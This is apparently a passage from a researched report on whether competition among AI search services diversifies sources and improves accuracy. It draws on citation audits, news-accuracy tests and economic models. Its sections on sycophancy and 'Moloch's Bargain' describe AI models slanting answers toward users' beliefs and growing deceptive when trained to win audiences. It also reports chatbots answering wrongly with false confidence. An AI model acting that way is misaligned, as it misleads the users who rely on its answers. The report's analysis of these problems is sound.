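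Schwartz mentions a June 2026 requirement that Google also let British users transfer their search data to authorised companies, such as rewards platforms and services that offer personalised discounts. A search engine could learn something about an individual from such a transfer, but it would need data from a great many volunteers to answer rare queries as well as Google does.

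## Do more search services lead people to more varied sources?

Two search services usually cite different pages for the same question, even when the same company runs both. Their answers differ much less. A person who uses only one service doesn't see the different pages the others cite.

Provider diversity is how many independent search companies people use and how evenly their searches are spread among them. Source diversity is how many different websites the results draw on, and how evenly. Either can rise without the other. If five services all cite the same ten websites when asked about a weedy lawn, the last four add no sources. A single service that cites 50 websites offers five times as many as those five combined.

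### Measuring variety

Most comparisons of services use Jaccard overlap, the number of sources that two services share divided by the number that at least one of them cites:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two services each cite ten websites about lawn weeds, with three in common. Together they cite 10 + 10 − 3 = 17 different websites, so the overlap is 3/17, or about 0.18. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

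The overlap score also depends on how many pages each service cites. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers 396,188 citations over 90 days, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1. Even if Gemini always cited both of ChatGPT's pages, the overlap would be only about 0.2. A low score can mean that one service cites few pages.

Jaccard overlap ignores the order of the sources. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list, where people are more likely to look:

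RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d)

A(d) is the share of the first d results that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs over every depth d. p sets how fast the weight falls with depth. When p is 0.9, a common choice for lists of about ten results, agreement at depth 1 counts about two and a half times as much as agreement at depth 10.

Researchers often measure how popular the cited websites are with Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular sites. They can measure how concentrated the citations are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) or the Gini index. The Gini index is 0 if every cited site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few sites get nearly all of them.

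The HHI and the Gini index can move in opposite directions. A service that cites ten sites ten times each has an HHI of 1,000 and a Gini index of 0. If it also cites 90 other sites once each, its sources are clearly more varied, and its HHI falls to about 300. But its Gini index rises to 0.43, because some sites now get ten times as many citations as others.

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), whether Perplexity's or Google's models cited more varied news sources also depended on the measure. Perplexity's models cited more outlets (1,430 against 881) and gave a smaller share of their news citations to the top 20 (28.5% against 31.9%). But they had a higher Gini index (0.77 against 0.69), which means their citations were spread less evenly across the outlets they cited. OpenAI's models were the most concentrated by all three measures, with 707 outlets, 67.3% of citations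 going to the top 20, and a Gini index of 0.83.

Concept coverage measures the content of answers instead of their sources. Researchers list the separate points that appear in any service's reply to a query, then calculate the fraction that appears in each service's reply. If the replies about lawn weeds contain ten separate points in total and one service's reply contains seven of them, its coverage is 0.7.

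### How far the citations overlap

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini on December 7 and 8, 2025, and collected the AI Overviews that appeared. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of sources two services shared divided by the number that either gave. On the 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources, the average overlap was 0.18 between conventional results and AI Overviews, 0.16 between conventional results and Gemini, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. All three draw on Google's index, so services that share an index can still cite mostly different pages.

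Chance accounts for some of the difference between the services' sources. When the researchers ran 100 of the queries twice at the same time, the overlap between the two runs was 0.78 for conventional results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. A Gemini user can therefore get many new sources by asking again. But all three overlaps are far higher than those between different services.

On the same 100 queries, Google's and Bing's conventional results had an RBO of 0.14, lower than the RBO between Google's conventional results and either AI Overviews (0.23) or Gemini (0.21) in the full sample. So people could find quite different sources by switching to Bing long before chatbots existed, but few did.

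In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen and Chen (2025) asked AI services from different companies (Claude, GPT and Perplexity) for recommendations on cars and consumer electronics, then pooled all the websites that each service cited. The table shows the Jaccard overlaps.

| Services | Cars | Consumer electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Perplexity | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.15 | 0.15 |
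| GPT and Perplexity | 0.10 | 0.09 |

For each service, between 50% and 68% of the websites it cited were cited by neither of the other two. The few that all three cited were mostly well-known reviewers, such as *Consumer Reports* for cars and TechRadar for electronics. Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages one query at a time, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

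Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The four services cited 26,266 different pages. Their separate totals add up to 27,264, so at most 998 pages (under 4%) were cited by more than one service. The true share may be a little higher, since one page can have several addresses. At least 16% of the websites were cited by more than one service, a higher share than for pages because services often cite different pages of the same site.

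### Do AI services cite less popular sites?

In September 2025, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues sent 4,706 English queries to Google's conventional search and five AI systems for *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. The AI systems were AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that always searched the web and one that decided whether to. The queries came from sources such as Bing's logs, ChatGPT conversations, political topics and lists of popular products.

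In the conventional results, 89% of sites were among Tranco's top million, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. Of the sites that AI Overviews cited, 53% were missing from Google's top ten results for the query, and 27% were missing even from the top 100.

Not every AI system favoured obscure sites. The GPT-4o version that decided when to search cited less than one page per query on average, but the ranked sites it cited were typically more popular than Google's. Their median Tranco rank was 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google and 5,647 for Perplexity.

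Grossman and colleagues found that AI search used popular sites slightly less than conventional search overall, but much less for the first source listed. Tranco's top 1,000 sites made up 37.8% of sources in conventional results, 36.5% in AI Overviews and about 28% in Gemini. When they counted only the first source for each query, the figures were 52.7%, 40.0% and 32.6%. The first source matters most because an AI Overview shows only three links until the user asks for more.

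Some popular sites are missing from Gemini's citations because their publishers have refused access. Publishers can use robots.txt to block Google-Extended, which tells Google not to use their pages to train Gemini or ground its answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, although conventional search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21, including the *New York Times*, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, block Google-Extended.

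Google says that blocking Google-Extended does not affect AI Overviews. Yet AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than conventional search did, even after the researchers accounted for each site's popularity and subject. They could not establish why. Sites that block Google-Extended may share some other feature, such as a paywall, that makes AI Overviews less likely to cite them.

AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than conventional search did. A search service can therefore cite small sites more often while also citing its owner's own sites more often.

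A long list of little-known sites may also contain less independent information than it seems. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector and classed about 16% of those they could read as AI-generated. Of these, 97.1% came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. Copilot, which spread its citations most evenly (Gini index 0.49), also had the highest share of AI-generated sources, at 27.8%. ChatGPT had the most concentrated citations (0.65) and the lowest share, at 7.3%. If several small sites use language models to rewrite the same article, a citation audit counts them as separate sources, even though the rewrites add little to the original. The 16% is probably too low, because the detector missed about 31% of articles in a test on sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text.

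### Different sources, similar answers

Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to identify the points made in each reply. Average concept coverage was 0.78 for Google's conventional results and between 0.71 and 0.78 for the AI systems. The first five conventional results were usually enough for high coverage. AI systems that looked at more sites, and more obscure ones, did not cover more points.

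The AI systems did not always make the same points as conventional search results, though. On an average query, the overlap was 60–68%. They differed more on ambiguous queries such as "what is an example of inequality?", which could concern income, mathematics or other subjects. On the queries where the systems agreed least, conventional results had a median coverage of 67%, against 55% for AI Overviews. A written answer tends to address fewer interpretations of a question than a list of links can.

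This comparison probably understates what conventional search offers, because the researchers read only the titles, addresses and short extracts on the results page. Someone who opened the pages would find more points, including many that have little to do with the question.

AI answers also hide disagreement between sources, so an answer that cites nine websites can still present only one view. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that allow only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer. Google's top ten results all agreed on just 16% of the questions, but the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. Grossman and colleagues found that a third of AI Overviews opened by taking a side on debating questions, such as whether a country should reform its immigration laws.

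Chen and Chen also found varied sources but similar answers when they asked four AI services to name brands. Any two services gave the same answer 76–81% of the time for well-known brands and 71–76% for niche ones. The websites the services cited on cars and electronics overlapped far less. But some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as which camera brand is best known, so much of this agreement is unsurprising.

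### Obscure sites, famous brands

Even if AI services cite less popular sites, they may still recommend popular products. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) found that they favour famous brands. The researchers asked GPT, Gemini and Perplexity 80 questions in Italian about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. They asked each question in four versions, one with no information about the buyer and three with different short descriptions of the buyer. Each service answered each version ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, for a total of 19,200 answers.

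The researchers measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for its name on Google. With web search on, the most popular fifth of brands appeared in answers 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and the services cited those brands' official websites more often by a similar margin. These comparisons leave out brands that the services hardly ever mentioned, so obscure brands are probably at a greater disadvantage than these figures show.

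Turning on web search made no measurable difference to how much the models favored frequently searched brands. A brand that people looked up ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 with search off and 0.89 more with search on. The models learned this preference during training, and looking at current web pages does not correct it.

One reason may be that the models search for popular brands by name before they get any results. In travel, 45% of the brands that GPT mentioned from the most popular fifth were already in its first search query, compared with 7% for the least popular fifth. The search results also matter, since answers based on similar search queries tended to name similar brands.

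One experiment tested whether brand and product names alone affect how models rank product pages. Four models ranked five pages for each of 24 questions, with web search off. When the researchers replaced the real names on one page with invented ones, changing nothing else, its average position fell from 3.21 to 3.65. Less popular real brands did better than invented ones, but more popular brands had no clear advantage over less popular ones. In this test, brands benefited from being known to the model at all, which puts a company founded after the model's training at a disadvantage. However, the effect was less than half a place in a list of five, and a live search might make it larger or smaller.

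A search service can cite obscure websites and still recommend famous brands. Ten little-known gardening blogs, for example, can all recommend the same best-selling weedkiller. Monaco and colleagues checked where the recommended brands appeared in the sources, and in 36.2% of cases the brand's name appeared only on websites other than its own.

Kirsten and colleagues, like Grossman and colleagues, compared AI services with Google's conventional results. But Monaco and colleagues compared famous brands with average ones inside AI answers and did not include a conventional search engine, so their results can't show that AI search favours famous brands more than Google's results do.

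Chen and Chen found both patterns in one test. They asked ChatGPT and Perplexity 50 questions about cola and other soft drinks without naming a brand. Perplexity spread its citations more widely, while ChatGPT took about a fifth of its citations from Wikipedia. But major brands made up 67.9% of the names in Perplexity's answers and 56.3% in ChatGPT's. Many of the questions asked for the most popular or best-selling drinks, so Coca-Cola was a correct answer. Monaco and colleagues' questions, such as which motorcycle insurance to choose, are a fairer test of bias.

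Users can slightly reduce the preference for popular brands by describing what they need. When the question described the buyer, the link between a brand's popularity and how often the model mentioned it weakened by roughly a tenth to a fifth, perhaps because the model had to match brands to a budget instead of listing the best-known names.

### News and politics

About 24% of people look for information with AI every week, according to *AI's got news for you* by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. IPPR tested how ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews answer 100 questions about British news. *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed* reports that the *Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, while the BBC appeared in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. But the BBC appeared in 52.5% of AI Overviews' answers and 36% of Perplexity's, according to IPPR's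 *Revealed*.

These gaps are weak evidence of the quality of the BBC's reporting. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its work, while the *Guardian* has licensed its own. Perplexity often cites the BBC even though the broadcaster blocks its crawlers (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*).

Tobitt reports that each service relied heavily on a single news brand, which received an average of 34% of the service's citations to journalism. A 34% share alone adds 34² = 1,156 to the HHI. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated the index from IPPR's data and concluded that people who find news through AI draw on a more concentrated set of outlets than those who find it in other ways. The sample of a hundred hypothetical questions is small, but *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* had already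 found a similar concentration in OpenAI's models.

A choice of services could help most with news, because different services lack different outlets. Someone who never sees the BBC in ChatGPT could find it in AI Overviews. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in February 2026, when it tested six chatbots with 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC reports. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The researchers suspect that Grok's developer, xAI, is less strict about respecting publishers' blocks. If so, the services' sources differ partly because some companies follow publishers' wishes more closely than others.

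A greater variety of sources is not always an improvement. Grossman and colleagues asked conventional search, AI Overviews and Gemini what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Both AI services cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than conventional search did. AI Overviews made more use of the *New York Times* and Politico. Gemini, which the *Times* blocks, relied more on Fandom, a host of fan-written encyclopedias, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's chatbot.

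*VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) examined the sources that four AI services cited when answering election questions, including a week of data from Japan. The press received 46–61% of citations, pages that candidates, parties and others had published about themselves received 25–44%, and independent institutions received only 1–3%. A service could score well on source diversity by citing a different party's website in every answer, while giving voters little independent information.

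### Languages other than English

Asking the same question in another language can bring up almost entirely different websites. Chen and Chen translated 100 product questions from English into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. GPT cited almost none of the same websites in English as it did in each of the other languages. Google's overlap was mostly below 0.1. Claude's was much higher because it often cited the same English-language sites whatever the language of the question. Here too, the recommended brands changed much less than the websites did.

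Suzgun and colleagues found more reliance on English-language sources. They asked chatbots questions in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and nine of the ten most-cited websites overall were mainly in English. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For Russian questions, the English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most-cited Russian outlet.

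The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi with only 3.1% of citations, so most of the rest could have gone to many different Indian sites. But when services fall back on the same English sources, switching between them does not help someone who needs a local report. Relying on these sources also leads to wrong answers when their details differ from those in local sources.

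### What one person sees

Differences between search services give a person more varied sources only if that person uses more than one service. Suppose two services have equal numbers of users and news citations, and each takes 34% of its news citations from one outlet that the other never cites. Across both services, each of these outlets has 17% of news citations. Together they add 17² + 17² = 578 to the HHI, half of the 34² = 1,156 that the most-cited outlet adds within either service. News citations look less concentrated across the market, but a person who uses only one service still gets about a third of them from one outlet.

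Many people use both an AI tool and a conventional search engine, but they may not ask both the same question. Someone who asks ChatGPT about health and Google about shops gets one set of sources on each subject. Asking a second service the same question takes extra effort, and people have little reason to do it when the first answer is fluent.

A user can also find more sources without leaving Google. In Grossman and colleagues' data, an AI Overview and the conventional results below it each had about nine sources. The two lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.18, so together they contained about 15 different pages. Google now puts more sources on a single page than it did before AI Overviews, although most people will not look at them all. Chen and Chen report that Americans in the Pew study described earlier clicked a link inside an AI summary only about 1% of the time.

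When users do not click through to the sources, the sources affect them mainly by shaping the answer, and citations are a poor measure of that influence. According to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), the citations a service displays are not a full record of the pages it retrieved. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared answers with their cited sources and found that OpenAI's search model, AI Overviews and Perplexity all gave too much weight to Wikipedia and to long pages, and too little to government sites. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), news sites were among the most frequently cited but influenced the wording less than encyclopedia pages did. A count of citations will therefore exaggerate the variety of an answer that lists ten sources but mostly paraphrases Wikipedia.

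The way researchers query a service also affects what they find. Allaham and Diakopoulos used ChatGPT's website with search switched on and found that it cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer. *What Drives AI Citations?*, a later study that used different questions, found an average of 2.0. Perplexity averaged 7.9 sources per answer in the first study but cited none in 96% of its answers in the second. Many audits use the interfaces that companies sell to software developers, which can behave differently from the apps that most people use.

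None of these audits followed actual users, so they cannot show what people read, remembered or believed, or whether people who use two services become better informed than those who use one. To find out, researchers would have to record everything each participant sees on every search service they use, much as Allcott and colleagues' browser extension recorded searches on Google and Bing, and then test what the participants learned.

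## Does competition make search answers more accurate?

Competition should improve answers if people can tell good ones from bad ones and switch search engines accordingly. Switching is easy, but people usually ask about things they don't know, which makes the answers hard to judge. Some measures of accuracy have improved since late 2024, as more companies entered AI search, though nobody has shown that competition was the reason.

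### Can users tell?

Competition gives search services good reason to get a shop's opening hours right, because a user who finds the shop closed when it was listed as open knows the service was wrong and may try another next time. But a user who asks whether a herb lowers blood pressure may never learn that the answer was wrong. That user will choose a service on other grounds, such as speed, a friendly tone or an answer that sounds certain.

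Many people don't expect errors or look for them. In 2025 BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Allcott and colleagues' test with Bing's reversed results suggests that even people who look at poor results may not think less of a service because of them.

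### Competition between biased newspapers

Economists have studied a similar problem in newspapers. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant their stories to please them. A newspaper receives some data, d, adds a slant, s, and prints d + s. A reader who believes the figure is b gets this much satisfaction from it:

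U = ū − χs² − φ(d + s − b)² − P

Here ū is the basic value of reading the news and P is the newspaper's price. χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ how much the reader dislikes being contradicted. Maximising U gives the slant that pleases this reader most:

s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ)

Suppose trials show that vinegar kills 40% of lawn weeds, but all readers believe it kills 60% (both figures are invented). If readers value accuracy and agreement with their beliefs equally (χ = φ), a newspaper does best to print 50%. A second newspaper would lose readers if it printed the true figure, so it prints 50% too, and the two compete only on price.

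The result changes if readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between 20% and 60%. A monopolist that wanted to sell to everyone would print 40%, the true figure. Two competing newspapers would print 25% and 55%, because being further apart would let them avoid cutting prices so far. Each is less accurate than the monopolist, though a reader who averaged the two would get the right answer. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

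If readers care only about accuracy (φ = 0), neither a monopolist nor a competitor slants anything. This assumption probably fits a search for opening hours better, while the version in which readers care about more than accuracy suits searches about politics or diets.

The model needs some changes before it fits search. Most search is free, so services have little reason to slant their answers differently to avoid competing on price (though they could compete by showing fewer advertisements). If two services each had to give everybody the same answer, both would do best with an answer near the middle of users' beliefs. But a chatbot can give each person a different answer. Every service could say 50% to a user who hints at a belief in 60%, and 30% to one who hints at 20%. Users could then no longer cancel out the slant by asking a second service.

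The model also gives both newspapers the same data at no cost. It therefore leaves out the possibility that competing search companies might spend more on finding the right page, which may be the main benefit of competition in search. Another well-known model, in Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), is more favourable to competition because a rival's report can expose an error, though that benefit depends on people comparing reports.

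### Agreement and confidence

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they already believe. Researchers usually attribute it to training, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that a company could have reason to make its model sycophantic even if users did not reward agreement.

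In their theory, a company advertises how reliable its model is, but the model may be less reliable on the subject a user asks about. An honest model starts from the user's belief and moves towards its own evidence:

answer = belief + β × (evidence − belief)

β is closer to 1 for a more reliable model. Suppose a user believes that vinegar kills 60% of weeds and the model's evidence points to 20%. With β at 0.9, the honest answer is 24%. With β at 0.5 it is 40%, because weak evidence should change the answer less. A weak model that gave an answer below 40% would look more like the strong one. The company therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and this remains true even if users check every answer.

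Users may instead check mainly the answers that surprise them. Checks tend to expose a weak model, so the company may do better to keep some answers close to what the user already believes. Cheng and Reshidi prove that truthful answers are never the company's best policy, however users decide what to check. Their proof assumes that the company wants only to look as reliable as advertised, which leaves out lawsuits, professional pride and customers who test models carefully. But the result still weakens the argument for competition, because wanting to look better than rivals creates the incentive to distort answers.

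Some experimental evidence suggests that competing for an audience can make models less honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win customers, voters and social media users. Their performance improved modestly, but deception and disinformation increased disproportionately, even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The tasks involved persuasion, so a search service trained to answer questions might behave better. A friendly manner may also reduce reliability, as the title of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) suggests.

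### The Tow Center and the broadcasters

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools passages from 200 news articles and asked them to name each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 passages, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer.

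Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, declined to answer less often than the free versions and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. The theory would predict this if customers value getting an answer and seldom discover that it is wrong.

The researchers chose passages that Google's conventional search could trace within its first three results. The test therefore shows that AI services failed at something conventional search could do, but not which is more accurate in general. Few people search by pasting in a paragraph from an article, and the researchers tried each passage only once per tool.

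The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more ordinary questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reports where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

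They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited page did not support. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20%. Of the answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Most of the difference came from sourcing. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%, so switching assistants would have done very little to get someone more accurate news.

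The assistants did best on simple facts that rarely change. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, and Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

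The broadcasters were not neutral, because they were judging how AI companies used the broadcasters' own work, often without permission. They also did not rate conventional search results or news articles in the same way, so there is no baseline for the 45%. However, errors such as naming the wrong pope do not depend on the judge's opinion of AI companies.

The assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC test. The EBU also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while false information became more common. Users notice a refusal immediately and may switch to a rival, but they may not notice a wrong answer. Competition could therefore have encouraged companies to make their models answer every question, although web search also gave the models more information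 to draw on.

### Newer tests

In July 2026 the EBU was still citing its 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

The largest newer test covers Google's AI Overviews. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the summaries, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in the first round and 91% in the second.

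But the links became less useful for checking. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. Multiplying the figures gives the share of summaries that were both correct and fully supported:

October 2025: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 54%

February 2026: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40%

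Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble ordinary searches. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. That answers the complaint about mistakes, but SimpleQA's questions are still harder than most searches.

The figures for how often sources support the summaries are less certain. A summary fails if any of its claims lacks support, even one the user did not ask about. Oumi compared each summary only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so the evidence may sometimes have been elsewhere on the page. Oumi, which sells tools for building language models, used such models to judge the answers, and people checked a small sample of those judgments.

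Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots' consistency by asking several of them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* calls the results mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some models presented outdated figures as current or described rules in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

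AI services still struggled with breaking news. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when *Wired* asked them about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, some gave wildly inaccurate answers, including a denial that it had happened.

### Improvement and its causes

Two of these projects allow a comparison over time. The BBC figures below come only from British questions, which the BBC tested in December 2024 and again in mid-2025.

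| Share of answers | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| BBC: any significant problem | 51% | 37% |
| BBC: significant inaccuracy | 31% | 25% |
| BBC: too little context | 22% | 13% |
| BBC: opinion confused with fact | 12% | 3% |
| Oumi: wrong answer | 15% | 9% |
| Oumi: correct answer not fully supported by its links | 37% | 56% |

The BBC rated 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. With samples of that size, chance could explain the change in inaccuracy but is very unlikely to explain the fall from 51% to 37%. The BBC also tested paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second, which may explain part of the difference.

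Answers therefore seem to have improved while competition was growing, although they became harder to check against their links. This does not show that competition caused the improvement. Language models were getting better because of research and more computing power, and a monopolist would also have had some reason to use the better models. The improvement may also have increased competition, since better models allowed new companies to enter search.

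Gemini's rate of significant inaccuracy in the BBC tests fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement. Competition may have pushed Google to work harder because it was behind, but Gemini also had the most room to improve, so it is hard to tell whether competition made the difference. A better study would follow the same services over time in countries that gained a strong local rival and countries that did not.

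### Advertisers in the answer

Users do not want search answers slanted towards advertisers, so competition is more clearly useful against this kind of slant than against slant that pleases users. A service that let advertisers influence its answers would risk losing users to a rival that did not. But users would have to notice the influence, and at least one rival would have to refuse it.

In the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Page and Brin predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of the top results for "cellular phone" in their prototype was a study of how phones distract drivers. Page and Brin thought a search engine paid to advertise phones would struggle to justify showing that study.

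An auction for advertising space sells the top position to whoever earns the most from it, who may not offer the best advice. The maker of an expensive weedkiller can pay for a click, but a university that gives away advice on pulling up weeds earns nothing from one. On a conventional results page, the user can see both and tell them apart if the advertisement is clearly labelled. An AI answer could recommend the weedkiller in the same sentence as the advice, and the user might not see the university's page.

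ChatGPT and Perplexity have both sold advertising, so users who leave Google do not necessarily escape the conflict of interest. A label on an advertisement beside the answer shows who paid for that space, but not whether commercial interests influenced the answer itself, for example through the choice of which products to compare. None of the audits described above tested for this. Researchers could do so by asking the same product questions before and after a company started selling advertising, and comparing the changes in its answers with those at companies that did not sell any.

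### Pages written to be cited

Companies can also try to influence answers without paying the search service, by writing pages that its model is likely to retrieve and repeat. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) reports that people can manipulate AI Overviews with self-published blog posts, and that a BBC podcast host did so. This single example does not show how common such manipulation is.

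Berjon argues that a single dominant engine is easier to manipulate than several that rank pages differently. He blames Google's dominance for the long personal stories that precede recipes online, because authors learned that Google ranked such pages well.

Competition would discourage companies from manipulating search results if it divided users among enough engines to make manipulation unprofitable. Suppose that reaching every searcher with a misleading page is worth $100,000 to a company, and that learning to manipulate each ranking system costs $20,000. Manipulating an engine with 90% of users brings in $90,000, for a profit of $70,000. If two engines each have half the users, the company makes a profit of $30,000 from each, so it manipulates both. If six engines have equal shares, manipulating each one brings in only about $16,700, which is less than it costs.

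On these invented figures, a market with two or three large services would not be much safer than a monopoly. Six search brands would not help either if they all showed the same supplier's ranking. AI services often cite different pages, so it should be harder to influence all of them with one page. But they also tend to recommend the same famous brands, and language models have made it much cheaper to write a separate page for each service. More competition would therefore raise the cost of manipulation only if the services were also vulnerable to different tricks.

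### Fewer visits to the pages behind the answers

A search service can be accurate only if somebody publishes accurate pages. For years, search engines sent publishers visitors in return for permission to index their pages, and publishers earned money from those visitors through advertising and subscriptions. An AI answer can use the same pages without sending many visitors to the publishers.

In the Pew study described earlier, people clicked an ordinary result about half as often when Google showed a summary. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary. Part of the difference in clicks may come from the questions, since Google tends to show summaries for those that a short text can answer. The *Financial Times* has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in visits from search.

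Visits from AI search engines do not make up the loss. Communications of the ACM cites early 2025 figures from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access. AI search engines supplied 0.04% of the visits that publishers received from other sites, while Google's conventional search supplied 85%. Even if visits from AI search engines had since grown fiftyfold, they would equal only about 2% of the early 2025 total.

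Mistakes in AI answers can also harm publishers. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Because publishers bear some of the harm, AI companies have less incentive to prevent these mistakes.

### Who pays for reporting?

Licensing could replace some of the lost income. OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, *The Atlantic* and others, and had made 17 news deals by February 2025. The *New York Times* licensed its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

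A licensing deal does not guarantee that a service will identify the publisher's work correctly. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT recognised only one of ten passages from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the newspaper's owner had a deal with OpenAI. *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers identified most accurately, but the tools still made mistakes.

Competition can make it harder to fund content that every search service needs. Suppose a local newspaper's reporting costs $1 million a year, and better answers based on it would earn search services an extra $1.2 million a year in total. If the newspaper would otherwise close, a single search company earning all of that would gain by paying the full cost. Four equal services would each earn only $300,000 of it, so none would pay the $1 million alone.

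The four companies could pay $250,000 each and all come out ahead. But each would gain more by paying nothing while the other three kept the newspaper open. A company can do this if its service can read the articles without a licence, find copies on other sites, or take the facts from another publisher's account. (Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts.) If every company reasons this way, the newspaper closes and all four services give worse answers about the town.

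Exclusive licences would reduce this temptation, because only the buyer could use the articles, but they would also leave users of the other three services with poorer answers. Search companies could avoid both problems by paying jointly through a collecting society, as radio stations do for music, but they and the publishers would have to agree on a price and on how to divide the money.

A dominant search company has more reason to keep its sources in business, but it also has more power to demand their work for free, so monopoly is not necessarily better for publishers. Competing services can bid against each other for material they cannot get elsewhere, as Google's and OpenAI's separate deals with Reddit show. Competition is therefore most likely to help publishers whose work is hard to replace and easy to withhold. Local news publishers may benefit less, because their reports are often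 easy to summarise once anyone has published them.

### The right to refuse

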